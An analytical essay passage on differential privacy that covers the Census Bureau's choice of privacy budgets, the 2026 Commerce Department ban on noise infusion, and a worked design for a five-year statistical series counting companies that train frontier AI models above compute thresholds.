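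The comparison is a strong answer for counties but a weaker one for blocks, where the added noise is half as large as the existing error. A three-judge federal court declined to stop the Bureau that June, and Alabama later dropped the case. The suit did make internal papers public. The plaintiffs' *Notice of Evidentiary Submission with Exhibits* (2021) lists messages from July 2020 about additional runs with a "large epsilon", when the public had seen only small values.

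The National Academies panel supported stronger protection in principle but concluded that the Bureau had adopted the method far too late. Major changes to the census usually go through years of trials, often during an earlier census. Staff first raised the method with outside advisers in 2016, and the Bureau added it to the official plan in December 2018, 16 months before Census Day. The Bureau had never tried it in a census and had no fallback.

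Users got the data later and in less detail as a result. The Bureau released nearly everything within two years of the 2010 Census, but after the 2020 Census the DHC took more than three years and the last file more than four. The pandemic delayed the first results, but the panel blamed the later delays mainly on the new method. The DHC has 36 tables at block level, compared with 73 in its 2010 counterpart. For detailed ethnic groups, four tables replaced 61 at the tract level.

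Cumings-Menon and colleagues point out that, unlike with swapping, outsiders can calculate margins of error, because the Bureau has published its code, settings and noisy counts. The panel accepted this but found the material too technical for most users, who wanted to know how far to trust a given number. It recommended that the 2030 Census publish unaltered population totals for every local government, which would greatly lengthen the list of exact totals.

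### Who should choose ε

The best-known theory of how to choose a privacy budget comes from John Abowd, who became the Bureau's chief scientist in 2016, and the economist Ian Schmutte. In a 2019 article in the *American Economic Review*, they treated accuracy and privacy as two goods that a statistical office produces from the same data. The best available algorithm determines how much of one the office must give up to get more of the other. The office can calculate this tradeoff mathematically, but the calculation doesn't determine which combination of accuracy and privacy to choose.

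Accuracy and privacy are both public goods in the economist's sense. Everyone reads the same table, and one ε covers everyone in it, so individuals can't choose how much of either they get. The office should therefore add up what all readers would pay for slightly more accuracy and what all the people in the data would pay to avoid the extra privacy loss. The best ε is where the two sums are equal.

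The active-company count makes a simple example. With Laplace noise, the average error is 1/ε. Let V be what all readers together would pay to reduce that error by one company, and let C be what all 40 companies together would pay to reduce ε by 1. The total cost of a report is

V/ε + C × ε,

which is smallest at ε = √(V/C). Suppose readers would pay $1 million and each company $100,000, which makes C $4 million. The best ε is then √(1/4), or 0.5. If the companies valued their privacy four times as highly, it would be 0.25, and the margin of error would double from ±6 to ±12.

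Nobody knows the two dollar amounts, and Abowd and Schmutte acknowledged that further progress depends on measuring them better. The sums also don't show who bears the loss. One company with a $50 million secret and 39 with nothing to hide can have the same C as 40 companies with moderate worries. In the 2019 presentation, DSEP's staff compared accuracy charts with re-identification rates without attempting such a valuation. The National Academies panel cited a call by Joseph Hotz and co-authors for a proper cost-benefit analysis, including the cost to society of data too noisy to use.

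Even someone who accepts the theory can object to letting an internal committee choose ε. If the choice depends on what people value, statistical expertise gives officials no special authority over it. DSEP had no members from outside the Bureau and did not deliberate in public. Feathers had to file a freedom-of-information request in April 2021 for its agendas and minutes (*Census DSEP committee meeting minutes*, 2021). The Bureau did not release accuracy figures for the final redistricting settings until July 1, more than three weeks after the decision, and did so because users asked for them (*Disclosure Avoidance System Production Parameters Metrics; July 1 Webinar*).

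Consultation did not fill the gap, because nearly all the input came from data users. Planners, demographers and tribal governments could find errors in the demonstration data and demand corrections, but the people whose records were at risk had no comparable way to see how much a larger ε would increase that risk. After each round of comments on a realistic budget, the Bureau raised the budget. Participation was low even among data users, and the last comment period for the DHC lasted a month and drew 11 comments.

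There is still a case for letting the committee decide. Its members had a legal duty to protect responses and a professional interest in good data, and they could examine confidential test results that no public body could see. Career officials are also harder to pressure than appointees, who might prefer noisier counts in some places than in others. Outside scientists advised them too, and the Census Scientific Advisory Committee's *Recommendations and Comments to the Census Bureau* (2022) came partly from a working group on differential privacy. That check is now weaker because the Bureau ended several advisory committees in March 2025 under an order from President Trump, as Government Executive (2025) reported. A 2026 Commerce Department order then overrode the career officials by banning added noise.

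How much privacy companies or residents should lose over a stated period is a political question. A legislature or an accountable official should answer it publicly and state how much accuracy that loss would allow. Dividing the total among tables is technical work, which a committee like DSEP is well suited to do. The Bureau gave both decisions to DSEP, which was free to raise the total whenever it found the total hard to divide.

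### When the decision returns every quarter

DSEP made its main decisions one product at a time and could stop after the last file. An office publishing a quarterly series on training compute would face the same choice 20 times in five years, each time having recently seen the previous quarter's disappointing figure. If it began at ε = 0.5 and officials raised that by 10% each quarter, a total budget of 10 per company would last for only 11 reports. By the twentieth report, the limit on a company's total privacy loss would be 28.6.

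The office might also face pressure to add more noise. The census has millions of respondents who rarely lobby and a well-organized community of data users. In the compute series, the 40 companies have lawyers and a direct interest in more noise, while the readers are scattered. If the office reopened ε every quarter, it could end up publishing figures that protect the companies very well but are useless to the public. To guard against pressure in either direction, the office should fix the total and the schedule before the first report and review them at long intervals, perhaps every five years.

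The census target is worth copying because the Bureau stated what the data had to be good enough for before anyone argued about ε. For the active-company count, the office could ask for a figure within 3 of the true count 95% of the time. That takes ε = 1 per report, or 20 per company over five years. If officials consider that too high, they can accept a margin of 6 or publish half as often. Once the target is met, any further increase in ε should require a new, public reason. DSEP's increase from 12.2 to 19.61 arguably had one, though only after the fact.

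Testing would be harder for a new series on training compute than it was for the census. Abowd and colleagues explain that the Bureau tuned its system on 2010 data because settings chosen by looking at the 2020 responses would themselves leak information. A new series has no earlier data, so the office would have to tune its methods on invented filings. It could later use its own published counts, since reusing them takes up no more of the privacy budget.

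In a series, unlike a census, leftover privacy budget can go toward later releases. When researchers found unused budget in the 2020 data, the Bureau had already published the data and could not use it. If better accounting showed after two years that the compute office had overstated its privacy losses by 5% of a total budget of 10, the office could use the difference for one more quarterly count at ε = 0.5.

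The Bureau's experience with recurring data is a reason for caution. In December 2022, it said that the science did not yet exist to protect its annual American Community Survey comprehensively with formal privacy methods. The compute series is a far smaller technical problem, since it would have two figures and the survey has thousands of detailed tables. But the same 40 companies would be in every compute report, whereas most households appear in the survey once.

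## Publishing without noise after the 2026 Commerce Department order

DSEP could set ε only while the Census Bureau was allowed to use noise. Department Administrative Order 216-26, signed by Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick, ended that permission when it took effect on June 4, 2026.

### The text and its interpretation

The order, published as the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), applies to the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the national accounts. It ranks three kinds of protection:

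- Coarsening, such as rounding, grouping or giving ranges, is the preferred method for every product.
- Suppression is a last resort, for cases where a law prohibits coarsening or where coarsening would substantially defeat the accuracy or usability of the product.
- Noise infusion, defined as adding random values to certain entries in a dataset, is off limits for every product.

Before the agency releases each product, its director and the Department's lawyers must evaluate the confidentiality laws that apply. Any conflicting statute or regulation overrides the order, so the legal duty to protect responses remains. The order does not state how much risk of disclosure is acceptable.

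Mather (2026) points out in *What Does "Coarsening" Look Like?* that the agencies had chosen their own methods for each product for decades. The new policy took effect without public comment, and the Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) calls it unprecedented, as far as the center knows. According to Quinterno (2026), in *Federal Policy Will Limit the Public Data Available to NC Communities*, the Department regards the ban as a policy choice it can make internally. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* attributes the policy to the Department and its Under Secretary for Economic Affairs, with technical guidance from the Bureau.

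Bureau leaders took questions at a statistics conference in Boston on August 2. Jarosz, Lee and Dick (2026) report in *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* that the leaders said the White House budget office had repeatedly raised concerns about noise. The Under Secretary, who could have best explained the Department's thinking, did not attend.

The Bureau's Disclosure Review Board, an internal committee of 12 people that clears official releases, applies the order. The board updated its guidance on July 31. Hart (2026), in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality*, reports that the guidance counts record swapping as noise and bans synthetic data, meaning artificial records that imitate real ones, as the final protection for a published product. Staff may still use synthetic data to fill gaps or test code, but they may not use differential privacy.

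The board still allows random subsampling and probabilistic rounding, in which chance decides whether a figure is rounded up or down. Probabilistic rounding needs DSEP's approval for each product and is not available for the 2030 Census. The line between banned noise and permitted randomness is hard to draw. In *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, the privacy researcher Ted notes that ordinary sampling and imputation (filling in missing answers by inference) also make estimates noisy.

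### Effects on recurring business statistics

Most of the Bureau's economic indicators already relied on suppression and continue as before. The Quarterly Financial Report, which covers corporate profits and balance sheets, had switched to noise and will return to suppression. County Business Patterns, which counts businesses and their employees by industry and county, has used noise for years, and the Bureau has not settled on a replacement method. Jarosz and colleagues mention one option under consideration, tiered access, which would reserve the more detailed data for approved users.

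The Quarterly Workforce Indicators still contain noise, applied through permanent distortion factors. They are among the employer-household products built on unemployment insurance records that states supply voluntarily, and the data-sharing agreements with about a dozen states require noise. The Bureau treats all of these products as one, so the noise continues until those agreements change.

BEA moved faster, applying the policy on June 10, six days after the order, in its annual release on new foreign direct investment, according to the Association of Public Data Users' *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"* (2026). For any frequent series, much will depend on the legal review. The Data Foundation's *Department of Commerce's Order on Disclosure Avoidance* (2026) lists as unresolved whether lawyers will clear a product only once or before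 every release.

The order has disrupted household data more. In August the Bureau indefinitely delayed the 2025 one-year results of the American Community Survey, and it expects the 2029 five-year file to be the first that fully complies with the order. The Bureau had planned to use noise in the 2030 Census, so staff have to redesign the protections before a public demonstration in 2027. Bureau leaders said no product would end because of the order. Figures already published stay unchanged, and staff can keep using internal files that already contain noise if they add no more.

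### The America First Legal case

The best-known lawsuit over census noise predates the order. America First Legal, a group that Trump adviser Stephen Miller co-founded, sued in September 2025 on behalf of Florida Republicans. The original complaint challenged both differential privacy in the 2020 Census and the imputation of people in group quarters, according to Loyola Law School's *Univ. of S. Florida College Republicans v. Lutnick*. A three-judge court dismissed it on February 3, 2026, because the plaintiffs sued too late. They filed a new complaint two weeks later, and on July 7 a divided court dismissed that too, mainly for lack of standing.

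The case now has little to do with noise. The University of South Florida College Republicans' *Jurisdictional Statement* (2026), filed with the Supreme Court in August, challenges the Bureau's addition of at least 10.9 million people to the count by imputation, and seeks rulings on standing and filing deadlines. Noise could hardly have deprived Florida of a House seat, because the Bureau added none to state populations. On October 14 the federal government asked the justices to uphold the dismissal. The Supreme Court's *University of South Florida College Republicans v. Lutnick* (2026) docket listed the case for a conference on November 13 and showed no ruling as of November 28. A win for the plaintiffs would reopen the argument about imputation but would not affect the noise ban.

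Brookings' *What's the noise?* (2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has questioned whether the Department had enough technical evidence and consulted enough experts. A new administration could also revoke the order before the 2030 Census.

### The arguments over accuracy, confidence and method

The Department's main reason is accuracy. The Data Foundation, which takes no position on the order, explains that a coarsened figure is true but less detailed, and a suppressed one is missing rather than altered. This is an advantage for the active-company count, because rounding a whole number to the nearest 5 never changes it by more than 2, while Laplace noise at ε = 0.5 has a 95% margin of ±6.

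APDU replies that modern methods are often more accurate than rounding, which is true of tables with many small counts. If 30 regions each have two active companies, rounding to the nearest 5 turns every count into zero, so the regions add up to zero instead of 60. With Laplace noise at ε = 0.5 added to each count, the sum would be right on average, with a standard deviation of 15.5. The Department is therefore right about a single national count but wrong about detailed tables. Even for the single count, the comparison covers only accuracy and ignores that rounding puts no limit on what an outsider can learn.

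The second reason is public confidence. Kristen Eichamer, a Commerce spokesperson, said that adding noise indiscriminately, even where no law required it, had cast doubt on the Department's figures. She did not respond when NPR asked for examples, according to Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data*. Bureau leaders added that noise is hard to explain, whereas users can see rounding and blank cells. The trouble over the 2020 demonstration data gives this argument some weight.

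Ted replies that differential privacy made inaccuracy more transparent, and that users objected partly because they could no longer ignore it. Dwork and six co-signers, including John Abowd, argue that respondents' confidence matters too, because people and businesses may stop answering if the agencies cannot guarantee confidentiality. Neither side has much evidence. Jarosz and colleagues heard only anecdotes from the officials in Boston, and the fall in responses is still only a prediction.

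The critics' strongest technical objection is that coarsening can fail to protect anyone. Dwork and the co-signers imagine a county with two towns, each with one brewery and one bottling company. The agency never publishes a figure for one business. It publishes only totals over two, grouped by town, by industry and by public ownership. With invented employee numbers, the example looks like this:

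| Published total | Businesses included | Employees |
|---|---|---|
| South Bend | South brewery, South bottler | 28 |
| Brewing | North brewery, South brewery | 50 |
| Publicly owned | North brewery, South bottler | 38 |

Adding the last two totals counts the North brewery twice and each South business once. Subtracting the South Bend total leaves 60, so the North brewery has 30 employees. A reader who also has the North Bend total can then find the other three businesses' employee counts by subtraction.

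The Bureau's leaders responded to the general concern by saying that its reading of the confidentiality law had not changed and that publishing re-identifiable data remained unacceptable. An agency can solve these equations before publication and withhold one of the totals. That is a fair reply for a small table published once, but a weaker one for large tables, where staff have to find every harmful combination. Withholding totals also always removes detail.

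The remaining dispute is about who should decide. Michael Hawes, the Bureau statistician who chaired the Boston session, called the balance between accuracy and confidentiality "inherently a policy decision". Hart, speaking from the floor, called ε a policy choice that staff had long presented as technical. At least three other speakers objected that the order restricts methods, which they considered a matter for agency experts. The Data Foundation reads the order as a standard for how far published values may depart from the truth, from which the choice of methods follows, but it concedes that the boundary is ambiguous.

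The objectors have the better argument. The order specifies the methods but leaves the Bureau to assess case by case how much risk is acceptable, which is a political question. If it had set a maximum risk and a minimum accuracy instead, it would have settled that question, and the Disclosure Review Board could have worked out whether noise was the best way to meet both limits.

Some critics also doubt the Department's stated reasons. Dwork and the co-signers attribute the order to political interests and cite a complaint from the Center for Renewing America, a conservative policy group, that differential privacy makes it impossible to determine individuals' citizenship status. Ted considers similar explanations but regards the motive as unknown.

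### How rounding leaks over time

Before the ban, the Census Bureau had adopted principles for protecting all its statistics. One was to track cumulative disclosure risk over time, according to its *Announcing the 2030 Census Disclosure Avoidance Research Program*. Formal privacy accounting tracked that risk when the Bureau used noise. Hart lists what will replace that accounting among the questions the Bureau has yet to answer.

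A rounded series shows why one is needed. Suppose the compute office publishes the number of active companies rounded to the nearest 5, so that 8 to 12 become 10 and 13 to 17 become 15. The chip supplier knows which of 39 of the 40 companies trained each quarter and wants to know about the fortieth, which trained in every quarter. In the third quarter, one of the 39 announces its first large run.

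| Quarter | Known active companies | Published if the fortieth is idle | Published if it trains | Actually published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 11 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 12 | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| 4 | 13 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

For two quarters, rounding protects the fortieth company completely. In the third, another company starts training and brings the known total to 12, just below the rounding boundary. The supplier can then tell from the published 15 that the fortieth company is training, even though that company did nothing new that quarter. If companies have a 90% chance of repeating their behavior the next quarter, as in the earlier example, the supplier also becomes 90% sure that the fortieth company trains in the second and fourth quarters, and 82% sure that it trains in the first.

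Even a reader without the supplier's order book can tell that the true count went from 12 to 13 if they know that one company entered and no other company started or stopped. From then on, they can keep an exact count using only public news of entries and exits, despite the rounding.

This happens whenever the number of other active companies is 2, 7, 12, 17 and so on, which is one value in five. If that number varies enough to make the odds one in five each quarter, independently of other quarters, the supplier learns the fortieth company's status with certainty in an average of four quarters out of 20, and has a 99% chance of learning it at least once. Rounding to the nearest 10 lowers that chance only to 88%, and leaves five possible figures for a count between 0 and 40. If the number of other active companies barely changes, the fortieth company's status may stay hidden for years or be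 revealed in every report.

A rounded count, like an exact total, has no finite ε, whether the office publishes one report or 60, so the office cannot use a privacy ledger to track the accumulating loss. It cannot observe the loss either, because it doesn't know which companies each outsider already knows about.

Probabilistic rounding replaces the fixed cutoff with probabilities. In the usual version, a count of 12 becomes 10 with a probability of 60% and 15 with a probability of 40%, so the published figure is right on average. Its standard deviation is 2.45, close to the 2.83 of the banned Laplace noise at ε = 0.5, but it gives weaker protection. An outsider who knows that ten other companies are active can infer from a published 15 that the fortieth is too, because a true count of 10 never rounds up. A true count of 11 is published as 15 a fifth of the time. An outsider can also average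 the figures over many quarters, as with fresh noise.

### A withheld figure that later reports reveal

Suppression has its own version of the problem. Suppose the office publishes total training operations on one type of chip and withholds any total that covers fewer than three companies. Figures are in units of 10^26 operations:

| Period | Companies | True total | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
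| Quarter 1 | 1 | 4 | withheld |
| Quarter 2 | 3 | 14 | 14 |
| Quarter 3 | 4 | 17 | 17 |
| Quarter 4 | 4 | 19 | 19 |
| Full year | 4 | 54 | 54 |

Every published figure satisfies the rule. But when the annual total of 54 comes out, anyone can subtract the three published quarters from it and find that the only company using the chip in the first quarter performed 4 × 10^26 operations. The withheld figure stayed confidential for most of a year, until the annual report, which is harmless by itself, made it possible to calculate.

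The standard defense is to withhold other figures as well, so that subtraction no longer works. Quinterno warns that this can create cascading gaps in the data. In a series, the office also has to do it in advance, because the quarterly figures are already public by the time the annual total is ready. At that point, the office can only withhold or coarsen the annual total. To publish the exact total, it would have had to withhold another quarter's figure when it was due, even though that figure might cover four companies.

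The pattern of gaps also reveals information. When a figure first appears in the second quarter, readers learn that at least three companies now use the chip. If it later disappears, they learn that some have stopped. A competitor who knows most of the users can often guess which ones.

The subtraction check suggested earlier for exact totals would therefore also have to cover every past report, with a computer treating all the figures as a system of equations and ranges. This is practical for 40 companies, and an office that cannot use noise should do it. The check can stop a particular dangerous report, but it provides no running total to show officials how much protection remains for the rest of the series.

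### Whether the ban reaches compute statistics

The order covers only products that the Census Bureau and BEA publish. The Bureau of Industry and Security is in the same Department but reports to a different under secretary, so the order would not cover a compute series it published. It also would not cover a series from the Energy Department or from a state office in California or New York.

For a series issued within the Commerce Department, that freedom could be short-lived. The order's general statement that noise is inconsistent with the Department's policies does not name any agency, and the Secretary could extend the ban by signing another order. The frontier AI bills before Congress would place their new regulators in the same Department. The ban could also spread informally, since other agencies have often adopted methods that the Census Bureau developed, as APDU points out.

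The order exempts work that the Census Bureau does for paying clients, but only if the product uses no data protected by the confidentiality laws that the order names. If the Bureau were hired to run the compute survey and combined company filings with its own business records, the survey would probably lose the exemption.

Control over ε therefore depends on control over the method. DSEP spent years choosing values of ε for the 2020 Census, and an official then made that choice irrelevant for future products by banning noise, without having to set a value. The same could happen partway through a series of compute statistics. If a secretary banned noise after eight quarterly reports at ε = 0.5, each company's total ε would be 4, and the first rounded count published after that would make it infinite. Restoring noise later would not make the total for the whole series finite again.

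The employer-household products kept their noise after the order because state agreements required it. The order also does not override statutes or regulations, so a compute office that wants its privacy budget to last five years should have the noise method and the limit on total ε written into the regulation that requires companies to file. A secretary who wanted to change either one would then normally have to propose a new rule and take public comments.

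## A five-year quarterly series worked through

A regulation that fixes the noise method and the total ε has to specify numbers. Those numbers depend first on how many companies would file, because the noise is the same size whether the true count is 5 or 500.

### How many companies would file

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, keeps a public list of models trained with at least 10^25 operations. In mid-2025 the list had 33 models from 12 developers, seven of them American. Only two, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, were estimated to have used more than 10^26.

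Two forecasts from spring 2025 cover the years since. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) covers both the 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds up to the end of 2028, and its growth rates imply about 77 models above 10^25 at the end of 2026.

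| | Models above 10^25 | Models above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's list, mid-2025 | 33 | 2 |
| Forecast for the end of 2026 | about 77 | about 30 |
| Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 165 | 81 |
| High forecast for the end of 2028 | 306 | 148 |

These are counts of models, but the office would count companies. Epoch AI's list averages 2.75 models per developer. At that ratio, 81 models above 10^26 would come from about 29 developers worldwide, perhaps 17 of them American. The true number is probably lower, since the companies already on the list keep training new models. Forty companies is therefore too many for a US office with a threshold of 10^26. Forty could be about right by the end of 2028 with a threshold of 10^25, where the same arithmetic gives 35 American developers.

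Officials and their advisers have also used smaller numbers. In 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that there were at most 15 companies. The independent experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a voluntary code for complying with part of the AI Act, assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would face the duties it covers. A design for the next few years should therefore also work with 15 companies.

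The number of runs in the invented series is more realistic. Epoch AI expects the number of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to grow from 30 to 80 during 2027, or by 12 to 13 a quarter, and the invented companies begin between 9 and 15 runs a quarter. But the forecast covers the whole world and excludes unannounced models.

Even a noisy official count could improve on what the public knows, because companies know their own compute far more precisely than outsiders can estimate it. Epoch AI could not tell whether another 22 models were above or below 10^25, and it puts Claude Opus 4 between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26, a range that includes the higher threshold. In its wider database, Epoch AI warns that estimates labeled "speculative" can be wrong by a factor of 30 in either direction.

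### The noise on the active-company count

The table shows how much noise the office would have to add to the active-company count under different plans. The Gaussian rows use δ = 10^−6 and the concentrated formula.

| Reports in five years | Noise | What the guarantee protects | Total ε | Standard deviation | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 annual | Laplace | one company, five years | 2 | 3.5 | ±7.5 |
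| 20 quarterly | Laplace | one company, five years | 2 | 14.1 | ±30 |
| 60 monthly | Laplace | one company, five years | 2 | 42.4 | ±90 |
| 20 quarterly | Gaussian | one company, five years | 2 | 12.2 | ±24 |
| 60 monthly | Gaussian | one company, five years | 2 | 21.1 | ±41 |
| 20 quarterly | Laplace | one company, five years | 10 | 2.8 | ±6 |
| 20 quarterly | Laplace | one company, one quarter | 2 | 0.7 | ±1.5 |

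If every count from 0 to 40 were equally likely, guessing 20 every time would give a typical error of 11.8. Every quarterly or monthly plan that protects a company for five years with ε = 2 does worse than that guess. With Laplace noise and a true count of 12, 15% of the quarterly figures would be zero or negative before rounding. An exact calculation lowers the Gaussian standard deviations to about 10 and 17, which is still too much noise for a count this small.

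Five annual reports at ε = 2 are useful only for detecting very large changes. The count has to change by more than 10 companies between two reports to stand out from the noise.

Quarterly reports at ε = 10 are better. A single figure is still coarse, but fitting a straight line to all 20 gives the total rise over five years to within about 4 companies, so a doubling from 12 to 24 would be obvious. With only 15 companies on the list, though, a margin of ±6 covers most of the possible range, and readers would learn little from any one report.

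### Four ways to get a better count

The simplest remedy is to publish less often. Each report then gets a larger share of the same total, and the 95% margins shrink in proportion:

| Total ε for one company | 5 annual reports | 10 half-yearly reports | 20 quarterly reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | ±7.5 | ±15 | ±30 |
| 5 | ±3 | ±6 | ±12 |
| 10 | ±1.5 | ±3 | ±6 |

The formal limit on privacy loss is the same across each row, but a few precise figures typically come closer to it than many less precise ones do. Suppose the total budget is 10 and the chip supplier wants to know whether the fortieth company always trained or never did. Starting from even odds, the supplier would typically become 89% sure after 20 quarterly reports, 98% after ten half-yearly ones and 99.7% after five annual ones.

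Infrequent reports also go out of date. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) estimate that training compute for notable models grows four- to five-fold a year. At that rate it doubles roughly every six months, so an annual report could miss a company's rise from well below the threshold to well above it.

Lowering the threshold increases the count without changing the noise. If moving from 10^26 to 10^25 doubled the number of active companies from 12 to 24, a margin of ±6 would fall from half the count to a quarter of it. The same change would not make the quarterly series at ε = 2 usable, because its margin is ±30. For that margin to be a quarter of the count, there would have to be 120 active companies, or 400 companies on the list if the same share were active.

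A lower threshold would also be politically hard to pass. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 so regulators can focus on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected in November 2026 to a proposed US safety cutoff at 10^25, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He said the cutoff could burden smaller developers and was about a hundredth of the level of leading models.

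Sacks's worry about costs applies less to statistics, since a small developer could answer one yes-or-no question without taking on any safety duties. His other point is harder to answer. If leading models now take about 10^27 operations to train, most companies counted above 10^25 would be far behind the leaders, who are the ones most readers want to know about.

Whatever threshold the office picks should stay fixed for the five years. The 2024 Federal Register notice predicted that more companies would cross the threshold over time, but added that future updates to it might limit the increase. Such updates are sensible for a regulator with few staff, but in a statistical series they would permanently keep the count small and the noise large. Erben and colleagues also warn that if a threshold follows the largest known run, a leading developer could move it by disclosing information strategically.

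A third remedy is to publish only whether the count rose or fell. The direction needs noise too, because publishing it exactly has no finite ε.

Suppose the count rises from 12 to 15. A reader who compares two noisy counts, each with ε = 0.5, sees a rise 80% of the time. If the office instead adds noise once to the change and publishes only the direction, it is right 89% of the time. The 89% figure assumes that the guarantee compares a company's record with that of an idle company. If the guarantee must cover any two records, such as one where the company starts and one where it stops, a single company can shift the change by 2 and the figure drops to 76%.

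In a quarter when nothing changed, the office would be equally likely to announce a rise or a fall. Comparing the average of four noisy quarterly counts with the previous year's average works better. It correctly shows a rise of 3 about 93% of the time, and readers still get the counts.

The last option is weaker protection, covering only one company's data for one quarter. This gives the smallest margin in the accuracy table, ±1.5, but the limit for a company over all 20 reports is then 40. Even the single quarter has little protection if companies repeat their behavior 90% of the time, because an outsider who starts at 50% could become 99.8% certain about a quarter in the middle of the series.

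The writer of a press release about quarterly counts with a margin of ±6 will also be tempted to quote the ε of 0.5 for one quarter and omit the total ε of 10 for the five years.

### A budget for both figures

The calculations so far give the whole budget to the active-company count, but the invented series has a second figure, and the office also needs a reserve for corrections. The running total of runs is too noisy to publish under a guarantee that covers a whole company. The number of companies that have ever trained above the threshold can take its place. Here is one way to divide a total ε of 10:

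| Use | ε | With 20 quarterly reports | With 10 half-yearly reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active-company counts | 7 | ±8.6 each | ±4.3 each |
| Companies that have ever trained | 2 | ±6.2 by the last report | ±4.4 by the last report |
| Reserve | 1 | two recounts | one recount |

With these numbers, quarterly counts are too imprecise to be worth publishing. If the published count were 12, the true count would probably be between 3 and 21. The half-yearly count has half the margin of error, and it would show the total rise over five years to within about 4 companies. It would still be informative with 15 companies on the list, if only to show whether a few or most of them were active.

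This gives the companies less privacy. The supplier would typically become 96% sure whether the fortieth company always or never trained, compared with 90% under the quarterly plan. That is a real loss, but for most developers of very large models, product announcements make the answer fairly plain. Companies would still file every quarter.

### Seven decisions and who should make them

Someone has to choose each setting, and every body that could do so has interests of its own.

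| Decision | Setting in the example | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of privacy | one company over five years | legislature |
| Cap per company | one entry in the cumulative total | statistical agency |
| Cadence | every six months | statistical agency |
| Total ε | 10 | legislature, advised by an independent board |
| Exact totals | only figures available without the filings | statistical agency |
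| Reserve | ε = 1 | independent board |
| Rule at exhaustion | stop unless the legislature approves a new total | legislature |

The privacy unit determines whom the law protects and for how long, so the legislature should choose it. Lawmakers like to promise both privacy and detailed figures, and a narrow unit lets them appear to deliver both. They also have to define "company". The 2024 proposal's definition covered corporations, partnerships and any other "organized group of persons" but did not mention common ownership. If two subsidiaries filed separately, their parent's limit would be 20 instead of 10.

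Setting the cap on how much one company may add to a total takes technical skill, which a statistical agency has. But the agency's reputation depends on figures that look precise, and a low cap reduces the visible noise by leaving out activity that few readers will notice is missing. The leading companies would also like a low cap, because it hides how far ahead they are. In the United States, neither the Census Bureau nor the Bureau of Economic Analysis could currently do this job, because the Commerce Department bars both from adding noise.

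A separate statistical agency should publish the statistics on dates fixed years ahead. If the enforcement agency set the dates because it already holds the filings, it would control when the public learns about the industry it supervises. It might bring forward a report before a budget hearing or delay one after a failure. The conflict of interest would be worse under the MONITOR Act, which, as Hashim and colleagues explain, would require approval before an advanced model's release, because a change in the number of active companies could then reflect the regulator's own decisions.

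An independent board should publish the margins of error and disclosure risks for several values of total ε, and the legislature should then vote on one. A possible model is the European Union's Scientific Panel, whose 60 independent experts support enforcement of the AI Act, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). But independence is difficult in such a small field. Erben and colleagues, who were outside experts, acknowledge that they based much of their guidance on limited data and informal conversations with employees of AI companies. Board members should have to disclose any income and shares from the industry, and some should be statisticians with no connection to it.

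The statistical agency has little to decide about exact totals, because it can publish one only if the figure is available without the filings. The enforcement agency is the bigger danger, because its officials read the filings and speak in public. If its director tells a legislative committee that the number of active companies has doubled, the director's statement releases a statistic outside the privacy budget. Officials should quote only the published figures. The reporting companies should also have no vote on whether to publish exact totals, because an exact total could help them estimate a rival's compute.

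The publishing office would rather not publicize its mistakes, so the board should control the reserve. If any amended filing triggered a recount, a company could use up the reserve by deliberately filing a wrong answer and correcting it later. The board should therefore approve recounts only on fixed dates or after public events.

**Exhaustion.** The agency's staff and funding depend on the series, so the agency should not decide whether to extend it. Companies that dislike the series could make it lapse by delaying a vote. The law can guard against both by ending publication after the tenth report unless the legislature approves a new total, and by requiring a vote on the board's recommendation a year before the tenth report.

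### A ledger that outsiders can check

The agency should publish a ledger with an entry for every figure that draws on the filings. This is how the first part might look if a change in the law prompted a recount in the second year:

| Entry | ε | Limit for one company so far | Reserve left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that have ever trained, all ten reports | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Active companies, first half of year 1 | 0.7 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
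| Active companies, second half of year 1 | 0.7 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Average of the two counts for year 1 | 0 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Active companies, first half of year 2 | 0.7 | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| Recount of the second half of year 1 | 0.7 | 4.8 | 0.3 |

The first entry covers all ten reports because each company joins the "ever trained" total only once. The average for year 1 uses no privacy budget because the agency calculates it from published figures.

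Each entry should also give the unrounded figure, the type and scale of the noise, the cutoff date for filings and the program version. A separate list should name every exact total and its public source. The ledger also has to state which records the guarantee compares. The 2.0 in the first row is based on comparing a company's record with that of an idle company. If the guarantee has to hide when a company first trained as well as whether it did, one company can change two of the half-yearly additions to the total, so the first entry becomes 4.0 and the limit for the full series rises from 10 to 12.

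Anyone can add up the ε values and compare the publication dates with the calendar. If the agency releases its program, outsiders can also run it on invented filings. In 10,000 runs with a noise scale of 1.43, the average absolute value of the noise should be within about 0.03 of 1.43.

The noise in a published figure must stay secret, because anyone who knew it could subtract it and recover the true count. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether officials redrew the noise until they got a figure they preferred, in which case the stated ε would no longer hold.

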